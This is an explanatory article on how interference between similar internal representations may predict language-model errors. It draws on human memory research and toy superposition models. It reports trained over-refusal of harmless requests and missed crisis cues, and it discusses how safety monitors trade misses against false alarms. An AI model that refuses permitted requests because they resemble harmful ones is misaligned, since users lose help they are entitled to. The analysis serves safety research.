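# Predicting safety-relevant model errors from interference between similar internal representations

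## What it means for one representation to interfere with another

A large language model represents each word, name or request as a long list of numbers. Items with related meanings tend to have similar lists. This helps the model apply what it learned about one item to similar ones, but it may also lead the model to use one item where another belongs. Researchers call this unwanted influence interference. The hypothesis that interference grows with similarity, called similarity-based interference, comes from the study of human memory. If developers could measure the similarity between a model's representations beforehand, they might be able to predict some safety-relevant errors.

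One such error is confusing one item with another. A patient's log gives a blood pressure of 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, and an assistant gives 128 as the current reading. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) uses this example to introduce an experiment that gave models up to 400 successive values for each of 46 labels and asked for the last value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of values, and most wrong answers were earlier values under the same label. Newer models can handle far more updates, but they still fail when there are enough of them. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on warehouse and software-release logs of 2,048 operations. GPT-5.6 Sol named the current state correctly in 9 of 40 cases, and Opus 4.8 did so in 18 of the 31 it finished. Both got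 all 40 right when the prompt stated the final state.

An assistant can also refuse requests it should answer. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite many harmful requests as harmless ones. For example, a request for ways to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents became a question about getting documents from the cabinet "legally and securely". They then trained a small Llama 3 model on only the harmful requests, with a refusal as the response to each. Before training, the model refused about 4% of the harmless versions, and afterwards it refused all of them.

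The opposite error is to overlook a rare harmful request because it resembles ordinary ones. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), a user mentions having just lost a job and asks which New York bridges are taller than 25 metres. A late-2024 version of GPT-4o offered sympathy and then listed bridges. Current models do much better. But Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis and found most models still too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

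### Vectors, features and similarity

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. One can draw a vector of two numbers as an arrow on paper, and the same geometry applies to the vectors in real models, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers. A feature is a property, such as "is a city", that a model encodes as a direction in the space of these vectors. The further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, found the directions for letter identity by averaging a model's internal vectors for each of 20 letters and comparing the averages.

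The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Here both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, and the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The dot product of a and c = (4, −3) is 12 − 12 = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0 and they are at a right angle. Doubling b to (8, 6) doubles its dot product with a but leaves their cosine similarity at 0.96, because cosine similarity ignores length.

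Suppose that a later part of the model needs to measure how much of a is present. It can take the dot product of its input with (0.6, 0.8), the arrow of length 1 that points along a. For a alone, the result is 5. If the model has added c to a, the sum is (7, 1) and the result is still 5. If it has added b instead, the sum is (7, 7) and the result is 9.8. The extra 4.8 comes from b, which contributes almost as much as a itself, and this is the simplest form of interference. A model that encodes more features than it has dimensions (superposition) cannot keep all their directions at right angles, so interference is hard to avoid altogether.

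### Attention, the residual stream and readout

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so representations of several items can be summed in the same vector, like a and b above.

Attention moves information between positions. The current position produces a query vector, and each earlier position produces a key vector and a value vector. The model takes the dot product of the query with every key, turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and computes the weighted average of the values. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats attention as retrieval by content. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) compares it to human memory. In this comparison, the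 query holds the retrieval cues, the keys index the stored items, and the values hold what the model can retrieve.

Each weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, so small differences in score matter. If the discharge reading scores 2.0 and the two earlier readings score 1.8 each (invented numbers), the discharge reading gets 38% of the weight and the earlier ones get 31% each. Although the discharge reading is the best match, the two outdated readings together outweigh it. Guo and colleagues derive the same effect for a single-layer transformer.

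Readout is the step in which later parts of the model, or a monitor attached to it, extract one item or property from a representation. Researchers often add their own readout, called a probe, which is a small classifier they train on the model's internal activity to detect some property. A probe can detect the correct answer even when the model gives a wrong one. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answered with an outdated value, Guo and colleagues' probe still gave the current value an average probability of 85%.

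### Two meanings of interference

Interference can mean retrieval competition or storage overlap. In retrieval competition, several stored items match the cue, and the wrong one is retrieved or weakens support for the right one. In storage overlap, similar items become less distinct when they are encoded, regardless of what is retrieved later. *Similarity of wh-Phrases and Acceptability Variation in wh-Islands*, a study of how people judge questions, likewise distinguishes between "retrieval interference" and "encoding interference".

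Experiments on human readers show that interference in storage and interference at retrieval can occur separately. *Retrieval and Encoding Interference* (Laurinavichyute, Jäger and colleagues, 2017) reviews the clearest cases. In one experiment, people read a sentence about "the barber that the lawyer saw" more slowly than one about "the barber that Bill saw". At the verb, readers have to recall who was seen, but the verb fits a common noun and a name equally well. The similarity between "barber" and "lawyer" therefore cannot affect how well either word matches the retrieval cue, so it must have interfered in storage. In the other experiment, people memorised the words "table", "sink" and "truck", then read about a boat that a man either sailed or fixed. They read more slowly at "fixed". They had stored the same words in both versions, but all four things can be fixed and only the boat can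 be sailed, so the interference occurred at retrieval.

In an intermediate case, the target survives intact but irrelevant material still enters the decision. *Mechanisms of Interference in Vibrotactile Working Memory* raises this possibility for people comparing vibrations on the skin, and Gong found something close to it in 15 small or older language models. The models read a series of letters and judged whether each one matched the letter a fixed number of places back. When they missed a true match, their most important attention components were usually on the right letter, and elsewhere in only 7–16% of misses. Sharpening the attention barely helped, but partly erasing the identity of the other letters helped a good deal, which suggests that those letters were influencing the decision. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large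 Language Models* that models hold several items in entangled form and have to suppress the irrelevant ones before readout.

Guo and colleagues' results point more towards retrieval. In Qwen, attention favoured outdated values more strongly when the answer was wrong than when it was right, and redirecting attention corrected many of the errors. The tasks and models differ, so both findings may well hold. The distinction matters for prediction because retrieval competition depends on how well the competitors match the cue, while storage overlap depends on how much the items resemble each other, so a measure of one may be a poor measure of the other.

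### A hypothesis that can fail

A competitor is an item that matches the retrieval cue partly or fully but is not the right answer. The hypothesis is that, with other causes held fixed, error rates rise with the measured similarity between a target and its competitors, and the wrong answers come from those competitors.

In the blood-pressure log example, the competitors are the earlier readings. In the filing cabinet example, the competitors are the harmful requests that the model learned to refuse, and "coming from the competitor" means that the model treats the harmless question as it would treat the break-in. In the bridges example, the competitors are the many innocent questions about landmarks, and the model answers as if it had been asked another of them.

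The hypothesis fails if errors don't increase with similarity, or if they do but the wrong answers don't come from the similar items. The second outcome is possible because dissimilar items may also interfere with each other. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* treats the similarity of two items and the storage units they share as separate quantities, either of which can cause interference.

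Existing data are mostly about where wrong answers come from. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, sorted 9,753 errors that 54 models made when asked for the latest of many values. Earlier values under the same label made up 56.1% of the errors, values from other labels 0.7%, and invented values 0.2%. This fits the interference hypothesis well, but in another 42.5% of the errors the model produced no value, which the hypothesis does not yet cover. The study also did not measure vector similarity, which a shared label does not guarantee.

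Holding other causes fixed takes work. More competitors usually mean a longer prompt, for example, so Wang and Sun ran a version with constant length and still saw accuracy fall. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, tested 49 models and found that every model family got worse at spotting suicidal statements as the preceding conversation grew. Among the twelve top models, which they also tested on longer conversations of different kinds, the decline depended on the content of the conversation and not on its length alone. Beyond length, five rival explanations come up again and again:

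- Attention picks the wrong item for some reason other than resemblance, such as its position in the text.
- The knowledge is absent: the model never learned the fact or no longer has it in usable form, so there is nothing for a competitor to displace.
- Frequent material wins because it is frequent, and would win against a dissimilar rival too.
- Wording alone cues the response, as when a model has tied the phrase "filing cabinet" to refusal.
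- The decision threshold is badly set: the model or monitor tells the cases apart but draws the line in the wrong place.

The explanation that errors come from misdirected attention overlaps with the interference hypothesis. If attention goes to an outdated value because its key is similar to the correct value's key, that is retrieval competition. Position is a separate explanation, and it has its own effect. When Guo and colleagues moved a mention of an outdated preference closer to the question and kept every message otherwise the same, Qwen's rate of outdated answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%.

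The effect of wording is harder to separate from that of similarity in meaning. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o reword their harmless requests more and more freely. After training that mixed refusals with ordinary helpful answers, the Llama 3 model refused 71% of the originals and 45% of the loosest rewordings. This drop would be expected if refusals depended on similarity in meaning, but also if they depended on telltale words that the rewordings removed.

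### Counting errors

Much of the evidence comes as counts of right and wrong decisions. Imagine a monitor that looks at 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful:

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 hits | 20 misses |
| Harmless (900) | 90 false alarms | 810 correct rejections |

Comparing false-alarm rates across different types of case can show interference. In one version of Gong's letter task, models had to report whether each letter matched the one two places back. Some non-matching letters were lures, which had appeared one or three places back instead. The models wrongly reported a match for a median 79% of lures and only 4% of other non-matches.

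Sensitivity, written d′, combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into one number that does not depend on the threshold. It is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For the table, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12; a monitor that guesses has a d′ of 0. If the operator makes the same monitor stricter, it might score 50 hits and 15 false alarms. Misses would rise from 20 to 50, but d′ would still be about 2.12 and no representation would have changed. Someone who looked only at the misses could mistake the shifted threshold for interference.

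AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A d′ of 2.12 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93 if both groups of scores follow normal curves of equal width. Gong used AUC to compare the models' answers with the information in their internal activity. At a distance of two, the answers separated matches from lures with a median AUC of 0.63, while a probe on the internal activity reached 1.00. Missing information therefore cannot explain the models' errors, although the probe's success does not prove that the models could have used the information.

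An operator cannot tell from either measure how many alarms will be real. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested a detector with an AUC of 0.879. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. Many harmful patterns are rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking or intent. At that rate, the monitor in the table would raise about 250 false alarms for every true one.

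## What human memory research predicts

Psychologists have studied interference in human memory for about a century, usually by testing people's memory for lists of words or syllables. Many of their results fit the hypothesis that similar items interfere with each other. In other experiments, similarity made no difference or improved memory. The outcome often depended on whether the similar items had the same answer.

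### One cue, two answers

Much of this research uses paired associates. People learn to match a cue A with an answer B, such as "toc" with "nem", and then learn a new answer C for the same cue, such as "rul". Psychologists call this the AB-AC design. Interference is retroactive when learning the later answer makes the earlier one harder to recall, and proactive when the earlier answer makes the later one harder to recall. A log that lists a series of blood-pressure readings for one patient has the same structure, with the patient's label as the cue and the readings as the answers.

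The syllables come from an experiment by Bugelski that *The Similarity Paradox in Human Learning* (Osgood, 1949) describes. Bugelski's subjects learned a list of ten pairs and then three more lists. For one group, these later lists paired the old cues with new answers, while for a control group both cues and answers were new. When everyone relearned the first list, the control group kept improving, while the group with the reused cues did markedly worse. In an experiment by Underwood, people learned zero, two, four or six lists that shared their cues with a test list, either before or after the test list, and recalled the test list 25 minutes later. Interference grew with the number of lists, both when they came before the test list (proactive interference) and when they came after it (retroactive interference).

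Practice can hide interference. People who learn several lists of syllables get better at learning syllables, which may offset the harm from the old answers. Siipola found a small overall gain when people switched to a new code, but they mistakenly gave so many old answers that Siipola concluded practice was masking interference, which recording only accuracy would not have revealed.

### When similarity helps

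Osgood explained why similarity sometimes helps learning and sometimes harms it by separating the similarity of cues from the similarity of responses. Hamilton and Gibson ran experiments with the same materials, using geometric shapes as cues and teaching people a second list after the first. Whether the second list helped or harmed memory of the first depended on the responses, and the size of the effect depended on how similar the cues were. The second list helped in Hamilton's experiment, where the responses stayed the same, and did harm in Gibson's, where they changed. Both effects grew as the shapes became more alike and were close to zero when the shapes were unrelated.

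For a language model, this means similar representations should cause errors mainly when the right responses differ. If a model represents two harmful requests similarly, learning to refuse one should help it refuse the other. But the similarity should make errors more likely if one of the requests is harmless.

The similarity of the responses matters too. Osgood taught people to link letter pairs with adjectives, such as "c.m." with "elated", and then gave the same letters a second adjective. All the new adjectives interfered with the old ones, but "high", which is close in meaning to "elated", interfered less than "left" or "low". In an experiment by Bruce, people who had learned "req-kiv" found "req-kib" slightly easier to learn than an entirely new pair. Osgood combined these results into a continuous surface, on which a change of response helps when the new response is almost identical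 to the old one and harms when it is clearly different. The shift from help to harm lies somewhere between identical and highly similar responses, but Osgood had no data to locate it.

There was also no good independent measure of similarity. Researchers could call two cues similar if people carried a response over from one to the other, but Osgood recognised that this was circular, because this carry-over is one of the effects that similarity should explain. In practice, experimenters relied on their own impressions or on a panel of judges. A developer's measure would be circular in the same way if it were based on how often the model confuses two representations.

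*Semantic relatedness retroactively boosts memory and promotes memory interdependence across episodes* (Antony, Romero and colleagues, 2022) tested Osgood's surface in five experiments with 1,000 people. Everyone first learned 45 unrelated word pairs, such as "sick-push". Some pairs then came back with a related answer ("sick-shove"), a related cue ("ill-push") or both ("ill-shove"), and others did not appear again. In the first two experiments, the new words were all close associates of the old ones. After 48 hours, people remembered the original pairs better if they had learned any of the three variants. After only five minutes, changing both words neither helped nor harmed memory. In later experiments, the new words ranged from unrelated to the old ones to nearly synonymous with them, and relatedness was measured by the cosine similarity of word vectors. Across the experiments, the benefit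 grew with relatedness.

The proposed explanation is reminding, in which seeing "sick-shove" makes the learner think back to "sick-push" and so rehearse it. Consistent with this, recall of the two pairs became more closely linked as relatedness increased. The benefit was only modest when people studied the new pairs without testing themselves. A language model that is only reading a prompt doesn't rehearse in this sense, although it might do something similar by restating earlier facts in its written reasoning. Similarity might therefore help a model, but the experiments don't show that it will.

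### Interference that builds up and lifts

In a common test of short-term memory, people see three words or letters, count backwards for several seconds to prevent rehearsal, and then try to recall the items. Keppel and Underwood showed in 1962 that performance depends heavily on earlier trials. *Components of Short-Term Proactive Interference* (Loftus and Patterson, 1975) reports that recall after a long delay fell from 99% on the first trial to 58% by the third. Because the delay did not increase between those trials, the drop points to interference from the earlier items.

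Interference may not cause all of the forgetting. Berman, Jonides and Lewis (2009) cite Keppel and Underwood's finding that people forget little or nothing on their first trial. But *Short Term Forgetting in the Absence of Proactive Interference* reports two experiments that tested each person only once and still found significant forgetting, though less than over many trials.

Loftus and Patterson tested whether later items are stored less well or are merely harder to retrieve. Their 256 students saw word triads in blocks of three trials, with all the words in a block from one category, such as metals. Immediate recall fell from 88% on the first trial of a block to 70% on the second and 61% on the third. The students then took a surprise final test on all the words. Because earlier recall would have given them extra practice, the comparison used only trials without an immediate recall test.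 Students remembered 30%, 30% and 28% of the words from first, second and third trials. If the later words had been stored less well, this final score should have fallen too. When students were given the category names as hints, they recalled slightly fewer third-trial words, but the difference disappeared when the analysis excluded words they had already given as wrong answers on other trials. The result favours retrieval competition over storage overlap.

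The competition also weakens when the material changes. Wickens, Born and Allen had people study three-letter strings from one category over several trials. According to Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012), recall declined with each trial, then rose nearly to its first-trial level when the category changed. Psychologists call this recovery "release from proactive interference".

Wickens, Dalezman and Eggemeier (1976), in *Multiple encoding of word attributes in memory*, later tested whether similarity predicts how much people recover. Five groups of 32 students saw the names of fruits on the fourth trial, and the groups differed only in whether the first three trials had shown professions, flowers, meats, vegetables or other fruits. Students could score up to four points, one for each word and one for the correct order. Those who had seen fruits throughout averaged 0.83, those who had first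 seen meats 2.21, and those who had first seen professions 2.83. Flowers produced about as much recovery as meats, and vegetables produced less. One would expect this order from the properties each category shares with fruit, since vegetables are edible and grow from the ground, meats and flowers share only one of these properties, and professions share neither. The order also agreed with a separate study in which students sorted category names into piles. None put professions with fruits, 25% put flowers there, 64% meats and 90% vegetables.

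The second experiment fit the prediction less well. Its final trial used soft drinks, and the earlier categories included alcoholic drinks, which 84% of students in the sorting study had put in the same pile as soft drinks. Such close categories should have interfered strongly. Instead, students recovered as much after alcoholic drinks as after meats, which only 35% had sorted with soft drinks. Wickens and colleagues suggested that many students thought of alcohol as bad and soft drinks as good, which made the two less similar in memory than the sorting implied. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Other changes that people notice easily, such as from verbs to nouns or from past to present tense, bring almost no recovery. The similarity that people report when they have time to think is evidently not always the similarity that causes interference. A researcher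 who tried several similarity measures on a language model and kept the one that fitted the results would therefore learn little about whether similarity can predict errors.

### The fan effect and its formula

Suppose someone learns that the lawyer is in the park, the lawyer is in the church and the lawyer is in the bank. The cue "lawyer" has three facts attached to it, so its fan is three. The more facts people study about a concept, the longer they take to retrieve any one of them. Anderson published this basic finding in 1974, and Sohn, Anderson and colleagues (2004) summarise it in *Differential fan effect and attentional focus*.

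ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition that Anderson developed, explains this as a division of limited support. Each item in memory has an activation. The most active item wins the retrieval, and the higher its activation, the faster the retrieval. The formula is:

activation = B + Σ W × (S − ln fan)

B is the item's base level, which is higher if the person has used the item often or recently. The sum runs over the cues that match the item. W is the weight of a cue, S is the maximum strength of the link between a cue and an item, and fan is the number of items linked to the cue.

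With S = 2 and two cues weighted 0.5 each, the target receives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 if both cues point only to it, because ln 1 is 0. If both cues also match two other items, the fan is 3 and ln 3 is about 1.10, so the target receives 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.90. If only one cue has a fan of 3, the target receives 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.45. One distinctive cue can therefore offset much of the competition on another.

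Because the formula is logarithmic, the first few competitors weaken a cue the most. Going from one item to two reduces the cue's strength by 0.69, but going from ten to eleven reduces it by only about 0.10. The accuracy of Wang and Sun's language models fell along a similar curve, although accuracy and activation are different quantities. With S = 2, a matching cue lowers the activation of its own target once the fan reaches eight, because ln 8 is more than 2. To avoid this, modellers have to choose S large enough for the biggest fan they expect. For the 400 values in Wang and Sun's largest test, S would have to be about 6.

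The formula separates the effects of frequency and competition, which are easy to confuse. Frequency acts through B, and competition acts through the fan. The fan only counts the items that match a cue, and each item either matches or doesn't. This version of ACT-R therefore predicts that more competitors do more harm, but not whether a close competitor does more harm than a distant one.

The number of facts linked to a concept, called its fan, can be a misleading guide to interference. Sohn and colleagues discuss a rival account in which the fan effect disappears when people can organise the facts into a single mental model. If a potted palm, a waste basket and a pay phone are all in one hotel, a person can picture one scene. If one pay phone is in three places, each place needs its own scene and the scenes compete, even though the fan is three in both cases. Similarly, how much several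 facts about one person interfere with each other in a language model might depend on whether the facts fit together.

### Interference in sentence reading

Researchers have applied the same formula to reading. When people reach "himself" in a sentence, they have to retrieve the person it refers to. Suppose this is "the surgeon" and the sentence also mentions either Jonathan or Jennifer, whom the grammar rules out. Only Jonathan matches the masculine cue. If he is in the sentence, the cue has a fan of two, and with the numbers above the surgeon's support falls from 2 to 1.65, so reading should slow down. The model predicts the opposite when the right noun matches poorly. If the sentence has "herself" and readers assume that surgeons are men, mentioning Jennifer should speed up reading, because both nouns partly match and readers use whichever they retrieve first.

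Engelmann, Jäger and Vasishth (2019), in *The Effect of Prominence and Cue Association on Retrieval Processes*, tested these predictions against 77 published comparisons of reading times. The model had only partial success. It allowed for two patterns of results, but the published data appeared to show four. In their revised model, a competitor's prominence affects how much it interferes, and a cue can be linked to several features to different degrees. The revised model fitted better, but many of the experiments had too few participants to show which model was right, and some of the unexpected patterns might disappear in larger experiments. The evidence from sentence reading for similarity-based interference is therefore weaker than a list of positive studies would suggest.

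### Summed similarity and false memories

ACT-R selects one item, whereas global-matching models explain how people recognise something without retrieving any particular item. These models add up the test item's similarities to everything the person has studied, and predict that the person will answer "old" if the total is high enough.

Suppose a person studies the pairs "cat-lamp" and "shoe-river" and is then asked whether "cat-river" was on the list. The recombined pair matches half of each studied pair. A memory model that simply adds these matches gives it a score of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as a pair that was on the list. Some models avoid this by raising each match to the third power before adding. A studied pair still scores 1, but the recombined pair scores 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25, and a pair of new words scores 0. These models therefore predict that people will accept recombined pairs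 more often than new ones and less often than studied ones. A safety monitor that scored requests by their total resemblance to known harmful ones could make the same mistake as the additive model, for example when a harmless request combines parts of several harmful ones.

Similar material should also increase both correct and mistaken "old" responses, because every test item gains support from the rest of the list. Reicher, Ligon and Conrad (1969) found this pattern in a short-term memory test with yes-or-no answers. When the items on a list were more alike, people had more hits and more false alarms. Their sensitivity fell, although looking only at the hits would have made similarity seem helpful.

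False memories of related words are a more dramatic case. Roediger and McDermott had people study lists of words associated with a missing word. A list for "sleep", for instance, might include "bed", "tired" and "dream". People often recalled or recognised the missing word as if it had been on the list. A global-matching model easily explains the false recognition, because "sleep" resembles many studied words at once. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott's *Norms for word lists that create false memories* tested 36 lists designed to produce this effect and found large differences between them. With the most effective lists, 60% or more of people had the false memory.

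Some of these differences may come from the direction of the association. In the norms that Antony and colleagues used, 96% of people who saw "moo" thought of "cow", but probably fewer people who saw "cow" would think of "moo". The cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture such a difference.

Global-matching models also predict worse recognition for longer lists, but the evidence has gone against this. In a simple version, studying an item adds 1 to its match, and each item on the list adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise from n items has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √n, so sensitivity (d′) is 2 for a list of 25 items and 1 for a list of 100. Early experiments found worse recognition for longer lists. But the delay between study and test is usually longer for items on a long list, and people's attention may drift as they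 study. In 2001 Dennis and Humphreys argued that such differences caused much of the effect. It shrinks or disappears when experimenters control for them.

The models also predict that strengthening some items, for example by repeating them, adds noise and harms recognition of the others. In 1990 Ratcliff, Clark and Shiffrin reported no such harm, even though strong items do make weak ones harder to recall when people recall a list freely. One explanation is that a better-learned item becomes more distinct, so it matches other items less. Adding competitors may therefore do more harm when a language model produces an answer than when it, or a monitor, gives a yes-or-no judgement.

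### Intermediate similarity

Long before these models, Robinson proposed that interference is worst at a moderate degree of similarity. Practising identical material should help memory most, moderately similar material should harm it most, and unrelated material should fall in between. Several early experiments roughly supported the idea, but McGeoch and others found that interference kept increasing with similarity, even up to close synonyms. McGeoch suggested that even the synonyms might have been only moderately similar. Osgood objected that the theory didn't specify which degree of similarity was worst, so it could fit almost any result.

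More recent evidence suggests that different degrees of similarity cause different kinds of error. In *Erasing and Blurring Memories*, Sun, Fidalgo and colleagues (2017) showed people a coloured object, then a stream of five objects in other colours, and asked them to pick the first object's colour on a wheel. This gives more information than a multiple-choice test because answers scatter around the whole wheel if someone has lost the colour entirely, but cluster loosely around the right place if the memory has only become less precise. A statistical model estimated how much each kind of forgetting contributed.

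Very different colours caused the most random guesses and seemed to erase the memory. Colours of intermediate similarity tended to blur it, and people mostly resisted interference from very similar ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that the brain may suppress colours very close to the one it is holding. Very similar colours might also serve as imprecise reminders of it. The random guesses did not come from people reporting one of the later colours instead, so competing items can cause errors without appearing in the answers. These were short tests of colour memory, and the results may not apply to words. Still, a test of language models that scored answers only as right or wrong could not distinguish a slightly inaccurate reading from one unrelated to the log.

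### People and networks that learn in sequence

*Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun et al., 2025) compared about 300 people with small neural networks on the same task. Both learned where six plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. A single rule linked the two seasons. For example, each plant's winter location might be 120° clockwise from its summer location. Both then learned six new plants, whose rule was the same, differed by 30° (near) or differed by 180° (far). Finally, both returned to the first plants.

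Near-group networks learned the similar second rule quickly, but then applied it to the first plants as well. Far-group networks went back to the first rule without trouble. Near-group networks represented both sets of plants in the same two-dimensional plane, while far-group networks added a second plane at a right angle to the first. People's behavior showed the same pattern less strongly. The near group found the new plants easier than the far group did, but was more likely to apply the wrong rule when returning to the old ones.

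About 48% of the near group made this mistake and switched to the second rule. Holton and colleagues call them lumpers, and call the rest, who kept the first rule, splitters. Lumpers were better at inferring the winter location of a plant they had never received feedback on (81% against 69%). Splitters were better at remembering each plant's summer location and whether they had first seen the plant in the first or second half of the experiment.

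The researchers reproduced both types by changing only the size of the networks' initial weights. With small weights, the planes in which the networks represented the two sets of plants were less than 1° apart, and the networks always applied the wrong rule. With large weights, the planes were 75° apart, and the wrong rule had a weight of only 0.2 in the networks' answers. The two rules were equally similar for both types of network, so which networks would fail could not be predicted from the tasks alone, but the angle between the planes did distinguish them. This supports looking inside a model for similarity, although these two-layer networks, trained on a simple task, were very different from language models.

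*Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* analyses a simple network mathematically and finds that the worst case is similar inputs with dissimilar outputs. This is close to Osgood's conclusion about similar cues with different responses. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025) fits the idea that intermediate similarity is risky. Its network learned faster when two tasks had identical dimensions and the same structure, but showed interference when the dimensions were similar but not identical.

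### Five predictions to carry over

The predictions below apply when the target and its competitors require different responses. The prediction about intermediate similarity is falsifiable only if the researcher decides before the test which measured values count as low, intermediate and high.

| Prediction | Evidence in people | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rise with similarity. | Interference grew as Gibson's shapes became more alike. | With length, position, frequency and wording held fixed, the error rate stays flat or falls as measured similarity rises. |
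| Errors come from competitors. | People give old answers to reused cues, but may also guess at random. | Wrong answers match similar items no more often than equally available dissimilar ones. |
| Errors rise with the number of competitors per cue. | Underwood's lists and the fan effect support this; list length in recognition mostly does not. | Adding competitors under the same cue does no more harm than adding the same amount of unrelated material. |
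| Changing category brings recovery. | Recall of fruits was far better after professions than after other fruits. | After a run of similar items, a switch to a dissimilar category leaves as many errors as no switch. |
| Intermediate similarity may behave differently from high similarity. | Intermediate colours blurred memories, while people mostly resisted very similar ones. | The rate and kind of error follow one steady trend from low to high similarity. |

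## What toy models of superposition predict

Research on human memory suggests that similar items can interfere with each other, but it doesn't explain why a neural network would represent different things similarly. One possible reason is superposition, since a language model has to represent far more features than its vectors have dimensions. Researchers study superposition in toy models, which are networks small enough to measure every feature and overlap. In these networks, they can work out exactly when overlap causes errors and sometimes predict them.

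### Squeezing features through a narrow layer

The standard toy model comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They trained small networks to copy a list of numbers through a layer with fewer dimensions than the list has numbers. Each number is the strength of one feature, and most of the numbers are zero because most features are absent from any given input. A text about bridges, for instance, rarely mentions blood pressure.

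The network first gives each feature a direction, multiplies the direction by the feature's strength, and adds up the results to get one short vector. It then estimates the strength of each feature. To do so, it takes the dot product of the short vector with the feature's direction, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. This last operation is a ReLU (rectified linear unit). In symbols:

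h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the original strengths, the columns of W are the directions, h is the short vector, b holds the biases and x′ holds the estimates. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close to x as possible, giving more weight to errors on important features.

A network without the ReLU never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, because interference increases the loss more than the extra features reduce it. Adding the ReLU makes the outcome depend on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.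 At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Opposite directions work well because of the ReLU. If one feature of the pair is present, the other gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero. But if both are present at equal strength, they cancel out and neither appears in the output.

### The pentagon worked through

Suppose that every direction has length 1, and that feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ. Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout of feature j is:

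readout of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every feature i except j

The first term is the correct answer and the sum is the interference. Each of the other features contributes its strength times its overlap with j. An absent feature has zero strength, so it contributes nothing, however similar it is to j.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart (cosine 0.31) and the others are 144° apart (cosine −0.81). The features are A to E, in order around the circle. If only A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours' readings down to zero. The table shows the final readings for three inputs.

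| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A and C are present, each adds 0.31 to B. The bias removes only half of that 0.62, so the network's output shows B even though B is absent. The output also omits A and C, because their overlap of −0.81 leaves each at only 0.19 before the bias and zero after it. When A and B are present, each adds 0.31 to the other, which offsets the bias.

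Elhage and colleagues found that trained toy networks lengthen their vectors to offset the bias. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, A would read 1 when active alone, and the false reading of B would rise to 0.45, which the bias would cancel. When both are active, A and B would each read 1.45, which is too high but still identifies the right features.

Overlap therefore causes harm only when competing features are active together, and the harm depends on which features they are. The false reading of B comes from the two features most similar to it, as the similarity-based interference hypothesis predicts. But the model misreads A and C when they are present together, even though they are dissimilar, and correctly reads the similar pair A and B.

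Rare features seldom occur together. If each of the five features is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 8% of inputs. If each is present in half of inputs, the figure is 81%. This is why networks represent more features than they have dimensions only when the features are rare.

### Overlap in larger models

Two-dimensional examples exaggerate interference, because random directions tend to overlap less in larger spaces. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions is a sum of m products, each typically about 1/m in size and as likely to be negative as positive. Most of them cancel, so the total is typically about 1/√m, which is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.1 in 100 and 0.016 in 4,096. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a small overlap is acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the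 number of dimensions.

Small overlaps can still add up. If 100 other features are present at full strength in 4,096 dimensions, their random contributions to the target would typically sum to about 0.16. If all 100 contributions had the same sign, they would sum to about 1.6, more than the target's own strength. In a large model, an unlucky combination of features can therefore do far more harm than any one pair with a typical overlap.

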